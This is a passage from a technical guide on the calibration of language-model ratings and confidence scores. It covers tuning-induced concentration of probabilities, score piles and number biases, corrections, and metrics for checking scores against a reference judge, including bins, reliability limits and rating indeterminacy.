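Here the token probabilities were the extreme ones, contrary to the common claim that written scores are extreme and token probabilities are moderate. Averaging over the two possible outcomes, 0 and 1, could not have made them more moderate, because the probability of 1 is already the expected score.

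The experiment changed the wording of the question as well as having the model write a number, so either change could have improved calibration. Asking "What is the probability?" instead of "Which of these is true?" encourages an intermediate number rather than a best guess. The researchers also started each written answer with "0." and let the model choose only the next two digits, which prevented it from writing "1.0", as it might otherwise have done often.

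Newer comparisons of base and tuned models mostly find that tuning worsens calibration, but they concern models' confidence in their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six pairs. Of a total increase of 15.8% in calibration error, 13.1% came from instruction tuning and the rest from the chat template, the fixed markers around each turn of a conversation. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found overconfidence on MMLU in models tuned on several different datasets, and suggested that the cause is a difference between the test questions and the tuning data.

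A user can't assume that a model is overconfident just because it has been tuned. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) had models sort users' requests into categories. After tuning, calibration got worse in five of eight pairs and better in three, with Qwen2.5-7B's error falling from 0.173 to 0.066.

### How training can favour a single answer

Probabilities may become more concentrated after pretraining because later training can reward a model most for always giving the most popular answer. Suppose a sentence in the training data continues with "heads" 55% of the time and "tails" 45% of the time. If the model gives "heads" a probability of $p$, its average cross-entropy loss is $-0.55\log p - 0.45\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.55$. Suppose instead that training gives a reward of 1 for the answer a person prefers, and that people prefer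 "heads" 55% of the time. The average reward is then $0.55p + 0.45(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1$. Developers usually limit this effect by adding a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

After preference training, a model can favour the preferred answer more strongly than people do, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. They argue that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where models put too much probability on one option whether or not it is right. Their four preference-trained models had calibration errors between 0.14 and 0.20. However, the researchers chose these models for their poor calibration and note that the official Llama-3.1-8B was reasonably well calibrated, so the results don't show how common the problem is.

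Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, had models complete a sentence about drawing a marble from a bag. With 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, when the correct figure was 50.2%. Across the marble questions, tuned models' distributions had on average 0.50 bits less entropy than base models'. Tuning also makes models more usable, which complicates the comparison. The base models gave only 30% to 54% of their probability to the two colours, while some tuned models gave them nearly 100%.

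In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) provide the most direct evidence that tuning causes the concentration. They asked models to produce one outcome at a time from a stated distribution. When GPT-4o had to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it chose A in all 200 calls. They measured such failures by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to match the stated distribution, which is 0.3 here.

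The researchers then changed the weights of open models directly. They took the difference between the tuned and base weights and added a multiple $\alpha$ of it to the base model:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 1.25 goes beyond the tuned model. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1 to 1.25, the average distance from the stated distributions rose from 0.198 to 0.459 to 0.519 for Qwen2.5, and from 0.236 to 0.317 to 0.410 for OLMo-2. The prompt stayed the same, so only the weights could have caused the increase.

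Further pretraining didn't have this effect in Qwen2.5-Coder, which adds trillions of tokens of ordinary pretraining to the same base model. Its distance was 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base model and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned version. In OLMo-2, the distance grew at each stage after pretraining, from 0.236 to 0.321 with instruction tuning, then to 0.411 with preference training and 0.442 with reinforcement learning. Because each stage builds on the one before, these figures don't show how much each would change the distance on its own.

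Raising the temperature does little to spread out such concentrated scores. A 70/30 split between two tokens requires a gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ between their logits, but the gap in GPT-4o exceeded 14 on some tasks. Temperature divides the gap, so reaching that split would require a temperature of about 17, far above the service's maximum of 2.

The tuned models could still describe the distributions they failed to sample from. When GPT-4o gave all the probabilities in one reply, its average distance from the correct distribution was 0.03, compared with at least 0.43 for eight ways of requesting single outcomes. This test was easy because the prompts stated the proportions. In a harder test, GPT-4o estimated how Americans had answered 100 opinion questions. Its distance from the real results was 0.22 when it described the distribution and 0.46 when it answered as 100 different people.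 Similarly, models in the income experiment wrote sensible probabilities although their token probabilities were extreme.

The weight experiment supports this explanation of clustered ratings only indirectly, because it involved sampling from a stated distribution rather than rating a text. Someone using an open model can test the explanation by scoring the same texts with the base version, with a few examples in the prompt so that it replies with scores. Someone using a proprietary model can request 20 scores for one borderline text at a temperature of 1. If all 20 are identical, that suggests the distribution has collapsed.

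### Ratings that gather around 8

In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared ratings from Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B before and after alignment, the paper's term for instruction and preference training together. The models rated translations from 0 to 9, and each final score was the average of ten runs at a temperature of 0.7. The base models' scores varied, while the aligned models' scores gathered heavily around 8 in several languages, even where human ratings were distributed quite differently.

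The researchers measured this concentration with kurtosis:

$$K = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^4}{\sigma^4} - 3$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average score and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. $K$ is 0 for a normal curve and becomes very large when nearly all scores are close together and a few are far away. If 99 scores are 8 and one is 0, $K$ is about 95. But two equal piles at 0 and 9 give $K = -2$, the lowest possible value, so a search for high kurtosis would miss this polarised distribution.

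| Model | English–German, before | English–German, after | Nepali–English, before | Nepali–English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.27 | 128.17 | −0.34 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.41 | 52.92 | 0.58 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.53 | 21.05 | −0.64 | −0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.53 | 4.21 | −0.39 | −0.77 |
| Human ratings | 1.48 | 1.48 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The paper also gives 21.05 for the aligned Qwen2 in English–German. This is the same figure as for Llama 3 and is probably a copying error. Kurtosis rose in all four models for this language pair with either figure.

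The results do not uniformly support the paper's conclusion that alignment induces the bias. For translation ratings, across seven language pairs and four models, kurtosis rose in 15 of 28 cases, including all seven for Gemma but two for Llama 3 and one for Qwen2. For ratings of grammatical error corrections, it rose in all 12 cases. Sato and colleagues suggest that the effect was weaker for translations from Nepali and Sinhala because alignment data contain less of those languages.

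Comparing a base model with its aligned version shows the combined effect of the alignment training but not which part of it caused the change, and the developers had not disclosed all their methods and data. The base models' varied scores may also be partly noise. Sato and colleagues point out that a model that follows instructions poorly may score almost at random, which would look like an absence of bias.

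Higher kurtosis went with lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.60 on both tasks between kurtosis and how well the scores tracked human ratings. This correlation across models and datasets doesn't show that piles cause inaccuracy, because difficulty with a task might lead a model both to repeat one score and to rate badly. Alignment usually improved accuracy despite the piles. The aligned model's scores tracked human ratings of translations better than the base model's in 24 of 28 cases, and all four exceptions involved Gemma. Switching to a base model to avoid a pile at 8 would therefore usually reduce accuracy.

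The researchers tried three remedies on the aligned models:

- Raising the temperature reduced kurtosis, but accuracy was highest at 1.0 for Gemma and 0.7 for the other models, close to their usual settings.
- Giving less weight to scores the model used too often, based on the distribution of human ratings, cut Mistral's kurtosis in English–German from 52.9 to 3.4. But its correlation with human ratings also fell, from 0.20 to 0.15. On grammar corrections, Llama 3's correlation dropped from 0.18 to 0.02.
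- Changing the scale from 0–9 to 1–5 improved accuracy on grammar corrections for three of the four models, with Mistral's correlation rising from 0.25 to 0.33. For Gemma on English–German, 1–100 worked better than 0–9, though its correlation rose only from 0.08 to 0.14.

Spreading scores out is easy, but it only helps if the scores of the right texts change. Sato and colleagues consider changing the scale the most promising of the three approaches, but the best scale depended on the model and the task.

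### Preferences for particular numbers

A model may also favour certain numbers regardless of the text. To measure such preferences, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, asked models for random numbers within the rating scale. A model with no preference would give every number the same probability. They averaged the probabilities over ten wordings of the request and used the result to correct the model's ratings:

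$$\tilde{p}(s) \propto p(s)\left(\frac{1/n}{p_{\text{random}}(s)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

Here $n$ is the number of permitted scores, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. In the earlier example of the page about coffee machines, the scores from 0 to 4 had probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.45. Suppose that, when asked for a random number, the model gives 4 a probability of 0.6 and the other numbers 0.1 each. With $\lambda = 1$, the corrected probabilities are 0.08, 0.08, 0.16, 0.56 and 0.12. The most likely score falls from 4 to 3, and the expected score falls from 3.1 to 2.56.

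The researchers chose $\lambda$ using graded examples and tested five models on four tasks. In the version shown here, the request for a random number came after the rating instructions.

| Task | Rank correlation with human grades, before | After | Average squared error, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of answers | 0.130 | 0.138 | 1.75 | 1.69 |
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.380 | 2.15 | 1.02 |
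| Similarity of two sentences | 0.619 | 0.715 | 3.01 | 1.57 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.563 | 0.617 | 2.86 | 1.21 |

Much of the improvement came from Llama, whose correlation on sentence similarity rose from 0.07 to 0.47, while none of the other four models gained more than 0.06. The correction barely improved the helpfulness ratings. Most of the models gave a 3 to most answers but rarely chose 3 as a random number, so the correction raised the probability of 3 even further. A general bias towards the number therefore did not cause the pile of 3s.

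Changing the probabilities brought the ratings closer to human grades, so these results are evidence from an intervention. But the intervention changed only the output, and such a correction can help without identifying the cause. An older method, which measures a model's bias toward particular ratings by having it rate an empty input such as "N/A", had a slightly higher average correlation on sentence relatedness, 0.628.

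The numbers models favour when asked to pick one at random also look quite unlike the values where scores pile up on longer scales. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the exact probability of each number for 15 pairs of base and tuned models. Tuning concentrated the distribution in every pair. For numbers from 1 to 30, the tuned Gemma 3 4B gave 17 a probability of more than 0.999, although its base model had no particular preference for 17. The favourite number varied between models.

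When asked for a random number, the tuned models almost never chose the lowest or highest permitted number. Between 1 and 100, they also avoided multiples of 10 almost completely. Models seem to choose a number that looks random, as people do. Confidence scores show the opposite pattern, with Dai and Wang's models mostly writing 90, 95 or 100. A preference for random-looking numbers can't explain why ratings gather at 0 and 1, or at round numbers.

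Asato and colleagues found some preferences for the ends on short scales. Llama favoured the highest number, and Gemma favoured both the lowest and the highest. But in Ansari's study, the most common choice between 1 and 5 was nearly always 3. The studies used different wordings and ranges, and they handled replies that might not begin with a number differently. Ansari excluded models that put less than 10% of their total probability on valid numbers, whereas Asato and colleagues rescaled whatever probability the numbers had and describe no such minimum. Some of the preferences they report may therefore come from a small and unrepresentative part of the distribution.

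Models may also prefer some numbers because those numbers appear more often in training data. Lovering and colleagues note that numbers ending in 5 are more common in large text collections than numbers ending in 7. In their marble questions, base models were less well calibrated when the two numbers in the prompt differed more in frequency, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.71. For many tuned models the relationship was reversed. The researchers estimated frequencies from a public text collection because the models' training data were not available. Nobody retrained a model with different frequencies, so the evidence for this explanation is only correlational.

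A user can check whether a model prefers certain numbers by asking it for random numbers with the rating instructions in place, and by having it rate an empty text. If neither test produces the number where the ratings pile up, a general preference for that number is probably not the cause.

### Components that raise stated confidence

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP block, which transforms the information at each token. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that make it overstate its confidence. They had Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answer factual questions and then state their confidence from 0 to 99.

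The researchers started with wrong answers that had received high confidence and replaced each with the correct answer, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. They kept the cases in which this sharply reduced the model's bias toward high numbers, measured as the average logit of high numbers (such as 85 and 90) minus that of low ones (such as 10 and 20). They then compared the network's internal activity in the two versions and traced the difference to a small set of MLP blocks and attention heads, mostly in the middle and later layers.

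They then intervened on the ten highest-ranked components. For each component they calculated $v$, the average difference in its output between the version with the model's own wrong answer and the version with the replacement. While the model was stating its confidence, they subtracted part of this difference from the component's output $h$:

$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, calibration error on PopQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.063 for Llama. The gains were smaller on MMLU, where the best settings reduced the error from 0.281 to 0.188 for Qwen and from 0.171 to 0.074 for Llama. Changing the components changed the confidence scores, which is strong evidence that the components help cause the high scores.

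Lower calibration error did not always make the scores more useful. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.6 further reduced Llama's calibration error on PopQA, to 0.020, but increased its average squared error from 0.146 to 0.161. The scores matched the overall accuracy better but separated right from wrong answers less well.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the components respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct. In a follow-up test on Qwen, replacing the model's wrong answer with a different but plausible wrong answer reduced the preference for high numbers by 7.7, almost as much as replacing it with the correct answer, which reduced it by 8.5.

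The experiments measured only models' confidence in their own answers. They used small models, apart from a repeat on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that gave similar results. Nobody has shown that the same components raise ratings of other texts. The risk of inflated scores is most obvious when a model grades its own work. A developer can test for this without access to the model's internals by presenting the same answer once as the model's own earlier reply and once as another system's, and comparing the scores.

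## Measuring calibration against a reference judge

To check a model's scores against a reference judge, the user chooses the judge, puts its grades and the model's scores on one scale, sets texts aside for testing, plots the grades against the scores and calculates a few measures. One measure isn't enough because different scorers can do best on different measures.

### Choosing the reference judge

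The choice of reference judge can determine the result. SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries of news articles, includes ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that one model's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' average ratings were reliable, and the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the model's scores did, so the two groups apparently valued different things. A user should therefore pick as the reference the people whose decisions the score will replace, and name them when reporting the model's agreement with humans.

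A stronger model is a cheaper reference judge than people, and sometimes the only practical one, as with the 460,000 web pages that a Llama 3 model graded for FineWeb. But a scorer that matches a model also copies its harshness or leniency, which can be extreme. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared scores from 33 combinations of model, prompt and settings with ratings from American workers. The workers rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant acceptable without edits. They accepted 61.1% of the answers, while the models accepted between 3.0% and 97.9%, depending on the combination. Claude Opus 4.7 scored answers 3.23 points lower than the workers on average, so a scorer that reproduced its grades exactly would have no calibration error against Opus but the same average gap from the workers.

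Asking the model to grade each text several times doesn't remove this kind of error. Sunkavalli's study of Brazilian school essays and other collections found that repetition only "sharpens a biased estimate". A better compromise is to have the strong model grade many texts and people grade a random sample of them. The user can then report how far the scorer's grades are from the strong model's, and how far the strong model's grades are from people's.

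### Preparing the texts

Scores and grades have to be on the same scale, such as 0 to 1. Converting them treats every step as equally large, but graders may not use the scale that way.

The texts should come from the collection where the software will use the scores, because calibration depends on how common good texts are. Suppose a scorer gives a 1 to 90% of good pages and to 10% of bad ones. In a sample with equal numbers of good and bad pages, 90% of the pages with a 1 are good, but in a collection where only a tenth of the pages are good, only half of them are. For the same reason, the results of the clock-drawing study, which used about 100 drawings per grade, don't show how well calibrated the models would be on a clinic's own patients.

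A user who wants more evidence about extreme scores can pick extra texts by the score the model gave them. This doesn't change the average reference grade at each score, whereas picking texts by their reference grade would. Overall figures from a sample with these extra texts need weights that restore each score's normal share of the collection.

Scores will look better than they are if they are tested on the same texts used to write the prompt, choose the scale or fit a correction. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, set aside 30% of each dataset and tested every correction method on the same held-out texts. Related texts belong on the same side of the split because they can share mistakes. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, point out that several answers to one prompt often do, and pages that a search engine returns for one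 query probably do too.

### Four scorers and ten texts

Suppose the reference judge gives ten texts the grades 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. Four scorers rate the same texts:

- Scorer A gives 0 to the five worst texts and 1 to the five best.
- Scorer B gives every text 0.5.
- Scorer C halves each grade's distance from 0.5, so its scores run from 0.25 to 0.75.
- Scorer D uses exactly the judge's ten grades but in reverse order, giving the worst text a 1 and the best a 0.

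The differences are obvious on a plot with the score on the horizontal axis and the average reference grade of the texts with that score on the vertical axis. A calibrated scorer's points lie on the diagonal. Scorer A has two points, at (0, 0.2) and (1, 0.8), so its low scores are too low and its high scores too high. Scorer B has a single point, on the diagonal. Scorer C's points form a line twice as steep as the diagonal, and scorer D's line slopes downwards.

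The measures below quantify these patterns. In the formulas, $s_i$ is the score of text $i$, $y_i$ is its reference grade, and $n$ is the number of texts.

| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.20 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Mean squared error | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.0275 | 0.44 |
| Intercept | 0.2 | undefined | −0.5 | 1 |
| Slope | 0.6 | undefined | 2 | −1 |
| Rank correlation | 0.87 | undefined | 1 | −1 |
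| Concordance correlation | 0.83 | 0 | 0.80 | −1 |
| Distance between distributions | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |

**Binned calibration error** groups texts with similar scores into bins and averages the gaps between score and grade:

$$\text{CE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar{y}_b - \bar{s}_b \rvert$$

Bin $b$ holds $n_b$ texts with an average grade of $\bar{y}_b$ and an average score of $\bar{s}_b$. The table uses one bin for each score value. Both of Scorer A's bins are off by 0.2, so its error is 0.20. Most papers apply the formula to yes-or-no outcomes, where $\bar{y}_b$ is the share of yeses, but it works equally well with grades.

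**Mean squared error** compares each score with its own text's grade:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - y_i)^2$$

Its name is the Brier score when every $y_i$ is 0 or 1.

**The intercept and slope** describe the straight line that best predicts grades from scores:

$$y \approx a + b\,s, \qquad b = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(s,y)}{\operatorname{var}(s)}, \qquad a = \bar{y} - b\,\bar{s}$$

Calibrated scores have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1, like scorer A's, means the scores are too spread out, and a slope above 1 means they are too close together. The plot is still needed because a curve that bends above and below the diagonal can have the ideal slope and intercept.

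**Rank correlation** ignores the size of the scores. Spearman's version, the one in the table, replaces scores and grades with their ranks and calculates the ordinary correlation between the ranks, with tied texts sharing an average rank. Ties matter because some measures of order leave them out. In Lyu and Thompson's study, Llama-3.3-70B gave different scores to only 5.1% of the pairs of answers that workers had rated differently. It ordered 63.1% of those pairs correctly, but with ties counted as half right, its accuracy across all the pairs was 50.7%, barely better than chance.

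**Concordance correlation** (CCC) combines correlation with agreement in average and spread:

$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\operatorname{cov}(s,y)}{\operatorname{var}(s)+\operatorname{var}(y)+(\bar{s}-\bar{y})^2}$$

It reaches 1 only if every score equals its grade. In the example, the grades have a variance of 0.11, scorer A's scores have a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is 0.15, which gives 0.30/0.36, or 0.83. Essay-scoring papers usually report quadratic weighted kappa, which is nearly the same number when the grades are evenly spaced.

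**The distance between the two distributions** is easiest to calculate by sorting the scores and the grades separately:

$$W_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lvert s_{(i)} - y_{(i)} \rvert$$

Here $s_{(i)}$ and $y_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th smallest score and grade. This is the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. Subasic and colleagues prefer it to measures that treat grades as unordered categories because it depends on how far misplaced scores are from where they should be. Moving a tenth of the scores from 1 to 0.9 adds at most 0.01 to the distance, while moving them from 1 to 0 can add 0.10.

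### Why the measures disagree

A different scorer is best on each of three common measures. Scorer B has the lowest calibration error, scorer C the lowest squared error and scorer A the highest concordance correlation. Scorer D gives scores to the wrong texts and is the worst on all three measures, even though it is the only scorer whose score distribution matches the judge's exactly.

Squared error becomes more informative when the user splits it in two:

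$$\text{MSE} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar{s}_b-\bar{y}_b)^2}_{\text{wrong values}} + \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\operatorname{var}_b(y)}_{\text{differences the score hides}}$$

The split is exact when each bin holds a single score value. It gives 0.04 + 0.02 for scorer A, 0 + 0.11 for scorer B and 0.0275 + 0 for scorer C. Relabelling, which maps each score value to a new one, can remove only the first term, the error due to wrong values. Giving scorer A's scores the values 0.2 and 0.8 would lower its squared error to 0.02, and stretching scorer C's scores would lower its error to 0. Relabelling cannot help scorer B, which gives every text the same score. In real data, a variance of 0 can be misleading, because any bin that holds a single text has one. Scorer C's variance of 0 is genuine only because its scores follow an exact rule.

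Squared error alone can favour a scorer that barely distinguishes between items. In *Reasoning-Intensive Regression*, Tchuindjo and Khattab (2025) asked models how far into a flawed mathematical solution the first error came. They divided squared error by the variance of the correct answers, so always predicting the average would score 1. A small trained network whose predictions had collapsed towards the average scored 1.01, better than the 1.13 for GPT-4.1 with a detailed prompt. However, the network's concordance correlation was only 0.06, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4.1.

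*PRECISE* (2026), a study of search evaluation, calls a model well calibrated when it scores relevant pages close to 1 and irrelevant pages close to 0. This use of the term can mislead, because the property it describes is discrimination. Applying the same standard to graded texts would reward scorer A for its polarised scores.

It also matters whether the plot groups texts by score or by grade. After relabelling, scorer A is perfectly calibrated because the texts it scores 0.2 have an average grade of 0.2 and the texts it scores 0.8 have an average grade of 0.8. But the best text, with a grade of 1, gets only 0.8, and the worst gets 0.2. Any calibrated but imperfect scorer shows this pattern, and a user who grouped the texts by grade would wrongly conclude that the scorer avoids the ends of the scale.

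Rank correlation is the right measure for software that only sorts texts. For a filter, the most direct test is to count the texts it keeps. At a threshold of 0.8, the reference judge would keep three of the ten texts. Scorer A keeps five, and scorers B and C keep none, even though C ranks the texts perfectly and has the lowest squared error.

Averages can hide the same failure. In Lyu and Thompson's study, GPT-OSS-120B's average score was only 0.12 points above the workers' on the nine-point scale, but its acceptance rate was 17.3 percentage points higher because its scores bunched near the threshold. Small changes to scores near a threshold can also change many decisions. When Dey and colleagues adjusted a model's confidence in its own answers to mathematics problems, its highest confidence fell from 0.900015 to 0.899516. With a cutoff of 0.9, the share of answers accepted fell from 73%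 to zero.

### Calibrated on average, wrong for each text

Suppose half of the pages with a score of 0.6 are long and should score 0.8, and the other half are short and should score 0.4. The score is calibrated because the correct scores average 0.6, but it is wrong for every page. A user who applied it to a collection of short pages would overrate them all by 0.2.

Dey and colleagues state the difference as two conditions, which cover grades between 0 and 1 as well as yes-or-no outcomes:

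$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid s] = s \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[y \mid x] = s(x)$$

The condition on the left averages over all texts with the same score, while the one on the right averages only over texts that share all the information $x$ available to the scorer. The right condition implies the left, but not the reverse. Even the stricter condition doesn't require a score to equal every grade, because a judge may grade the same text differently on different days.

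In their example, a model gives each of its own answers a confidence of 0.8, and 80% of the answers are right. The other 20% all confuse minutes with hours. The calibration error is 0, although anyone who looked at the questions could tell which answers were wrong. If the model had reported 0.9 for every answer, changing the scores to 0.8 would have reduced the squared error from 0.17 to 0.16, but reducing it further would have required information beyond the score.

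The practical check is to calculate $y_i - s_i$ for each text and see whether the average differs from 0 within groups that matter, such as languages, topics, lengths or the systems that wrote the texts. This finds only errors that show up in the chosen groups, so grouping texts by length alone can miss a bias against one language.

### Bins and small samples

The calibration error depends on the bins. With one bin for each score value, scorer C's error is 0.15. With three bins of equal width, it is 0.09, because the middle bin mixes scores that are too high with scores that are too low, and their errors cancel. With a single bin, it is 0.

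When a model uses only a few score values, each value should have its own bin. With ten bins of equal width, eight would be empty for scorer A. If one score is very common, bins with equal numbers of texts would separate texts with identical scores arbitrarily. For continuous scores, the user can try both kinds of bin and distrust any conclusion that depends on the choice. For example, the apparent benefit of the 0–20 scale for GPT-5.2's confidence nearly vanished with bins of equal size.

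Calibration error can also depend on how the edges of the bins are defined. In *Learning LLM Preference over Intra-Dialogue Pairs*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3 Sonnet judge up to 30 times whether a line of dialogue expressed a customer's request, and used the share of yes votes as the score. Calibration error over five bins fell from 0.22 with one vote to 0.17 with 30. But the paper defines the lowest bin as starting just above 0, so a line with no yes votes falls outside every bin. If the calculation followed that definition, it left out all such lines, including every line judged "no" when there was only one vote.

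Small samples make well-calibrated scorers look miscalibrated. Suppose a scorer is perfectly calibrated, the grades within each bin have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the user has 100 texts in ten equal bins. The average grade in each bin will differ from its true value by about 0.05 by chance, so the measured calibration error will be about 0.05 instead of 0. With 1,000 texts, it will be about 0.016. An interval around each point on the plot shows how much the average could vary by chance. To calculate the intervals, the user can resample the test set with replacement many times and recalculate the averages each time, keeping texts that share a query or prompt together.

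Texts are usually scarcest at the ends of the scale, but *Explain then Rank* (Yu, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) used search data in which 58% of the documents from one source had the lowest of four relevance grades and only 6% had the highest. A scorer that gave every document a 0 would have a calibration error of 0.23 after rescaling, even though it is useless. Yu and colleagues therefore calculate the error separately for the documents at each grade and average the results, which raises this scorer's error to 0.50.

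Yu and colleagues' measure is useful for checking that rare grades aren't ignored, but it doesn't test calibration as defined here. Because it groups documents by grade, it penalises calibrated scorers for giving the best documents less than full marks. A scorer that always gave the average grade, 0.23, would have no calibration error but would get about 0.39 on this measure.

### When the judge disagrees with itself

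No scorer can match a judge perfectly if the judge would grade the same text differently tomorrow. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, shows how to calculate the limit. The grade that rater $j$ gives to text $i$ consists of a true grade, meaning the average over all the raters who might have graded it, and a random error:

$$X_{ij} = T_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

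If the reference is the average of $J$ such grades, its reliability is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between texts:

$$\rho_J = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/J}, \qquad r_{\max} = \sqrt{\rho_J}$$

A scorer that always gave the true grade would still have a correlation of only $r_{\max}$ with the reference and a mean squared error of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/J$.

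To estimate these quantities, the user has the judge grade the same texts again without seeing the earlier grades. Suppose the second grades for the ten texts are 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.7, 1, 0.7 and 1. Six texts moved by 0.2 and four did not move. The error variance is half the average squared difference, or 0.012. The reliability of a single grade, also known as the intraclass correlation, is

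$$\rho_1 = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B + MS_W}$$

for two gradings. $MS_W$ is the error variance just calculated. $MS_B$ is twice the variance of the texts' average grades, dividing by $n-1$, which comes to 0.231. The reliability is therefore 0.90, and the highest attainable correlation with a single set of grades is about 0.95. For the average of both sets, the reliability rises to 0.95 and the limit to 0.97. Scorer C's squared error of 0.0275 also looks better next to the 0.012 that even a perfect scorer would have. Ten texts are far too few for a dependable estimate, but the calculation is the same for 200.

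Many real judges are much less consistent. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), where people rated how safe streets looked in photographs, the reliability of a single rating was 0.138. Averaging the ratings for each image raised it to 0.525, so the highest correlation with the averages that could be expected of any model was 0.737. The study's model reached 0.262, so noisy ratings explain only part of its poor result.

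The limit can be much higher than the correlation a single human rater reaches. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 raters graded the fluency of second-language speakers. Their average was so reliable that a perfect scorer could have reached a correlation of 0.99 with it, but a typical single rater reached only about 0.6. A correlation of 0.6 is therefore a reasonable target for replacing one rater, but replacing the whole panel requires a much higher one.

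A scorer can agree with the average of two raters more closely than the raters agree with each other, because both raters make errors and a good scorer may make fewer. The agreement between raters is therefore not an upper limit, though researchers often treat it as one. In Uto's noisiest simulation, two raters agreed with each other at 0.48 on quadratic weighted kappa, but a perfect scorer agreed with their average at 0.80.

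Reliability also depends on which texts the judge graded. With an error variance of 0.012, the reliability of a single grade is 0.89 if the true grades have a variance of 0.10. With the same error variance, it is only 0.45 if the texts are so alike that the true grades have a variance of 0.01. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) therefore objects to treating low reliability as a defect of the judge. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats it this way when it interprets a value below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Its advice to check a model judge's consistency before comparing it with people is sound, but a fixed cut-off makes sense only for a stated set of texts.

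A model judge should be tested for consistency with repeated runs, just as a human judge should be tested with repeated grading. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that, on one set of chatbot conversations, Qwen 3 gave the same judgment in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. At a temperature of 0, the limit calculated from repeated runs may be close to 1 even if the judge is consistently too harsh. Likewise, having one person grade twice measures that person's consistency but not how much people differ, so a user whose standard is a whole panel should compare grades from different members.

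Random errors affect calibration less than they affect correlation because they average out within a bin. They make each point on the plot less certain without moving it in any particular direction. Lyu and Thompson had only one worker's rating for each answer, which limited how well any model could predict individual ratings but can't explain why 29 of their 33 configurations scored below the workers on average.

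### Texts with several defensible grades

Graders can disagree without either being wrong, which Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. The page about cleaning coffee machines with vinegar could reasonably get a 1 out of 4 from a grader who notices it covers the wrong appliance, or a 3 from one who knows the method also works on kettles. The average of such grades may be 2, which neither grader would defend.

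Having more than one reasonable grade distorts comparisons because graders usually have to pick one, and people and models may pick differently. Suppose that every grader and the model consider both 1 and 3 reasonable for the kettle page, but the graders usually choose 1 and the model always chooses 3. The comparison shows a large disagreement even though they agree on which grades are reasonable. A comparison can also hide a disagreement, when the model and the graders pick the same grade but differ about which others would be acceptable.

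Guerdan and colleagues propose asking graders to mark every grade they consider reasonable. For each permitted grade, the user calculates the share of graders who accepted it and the share of repeated model runs that accepted it, then squares the difference. In tests with 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models, the judge chosen by the usual single-grade method did up to 30% worse than the one chosen by their method at the eventual job, such as filtering out toxic comments or estimating how common they are.

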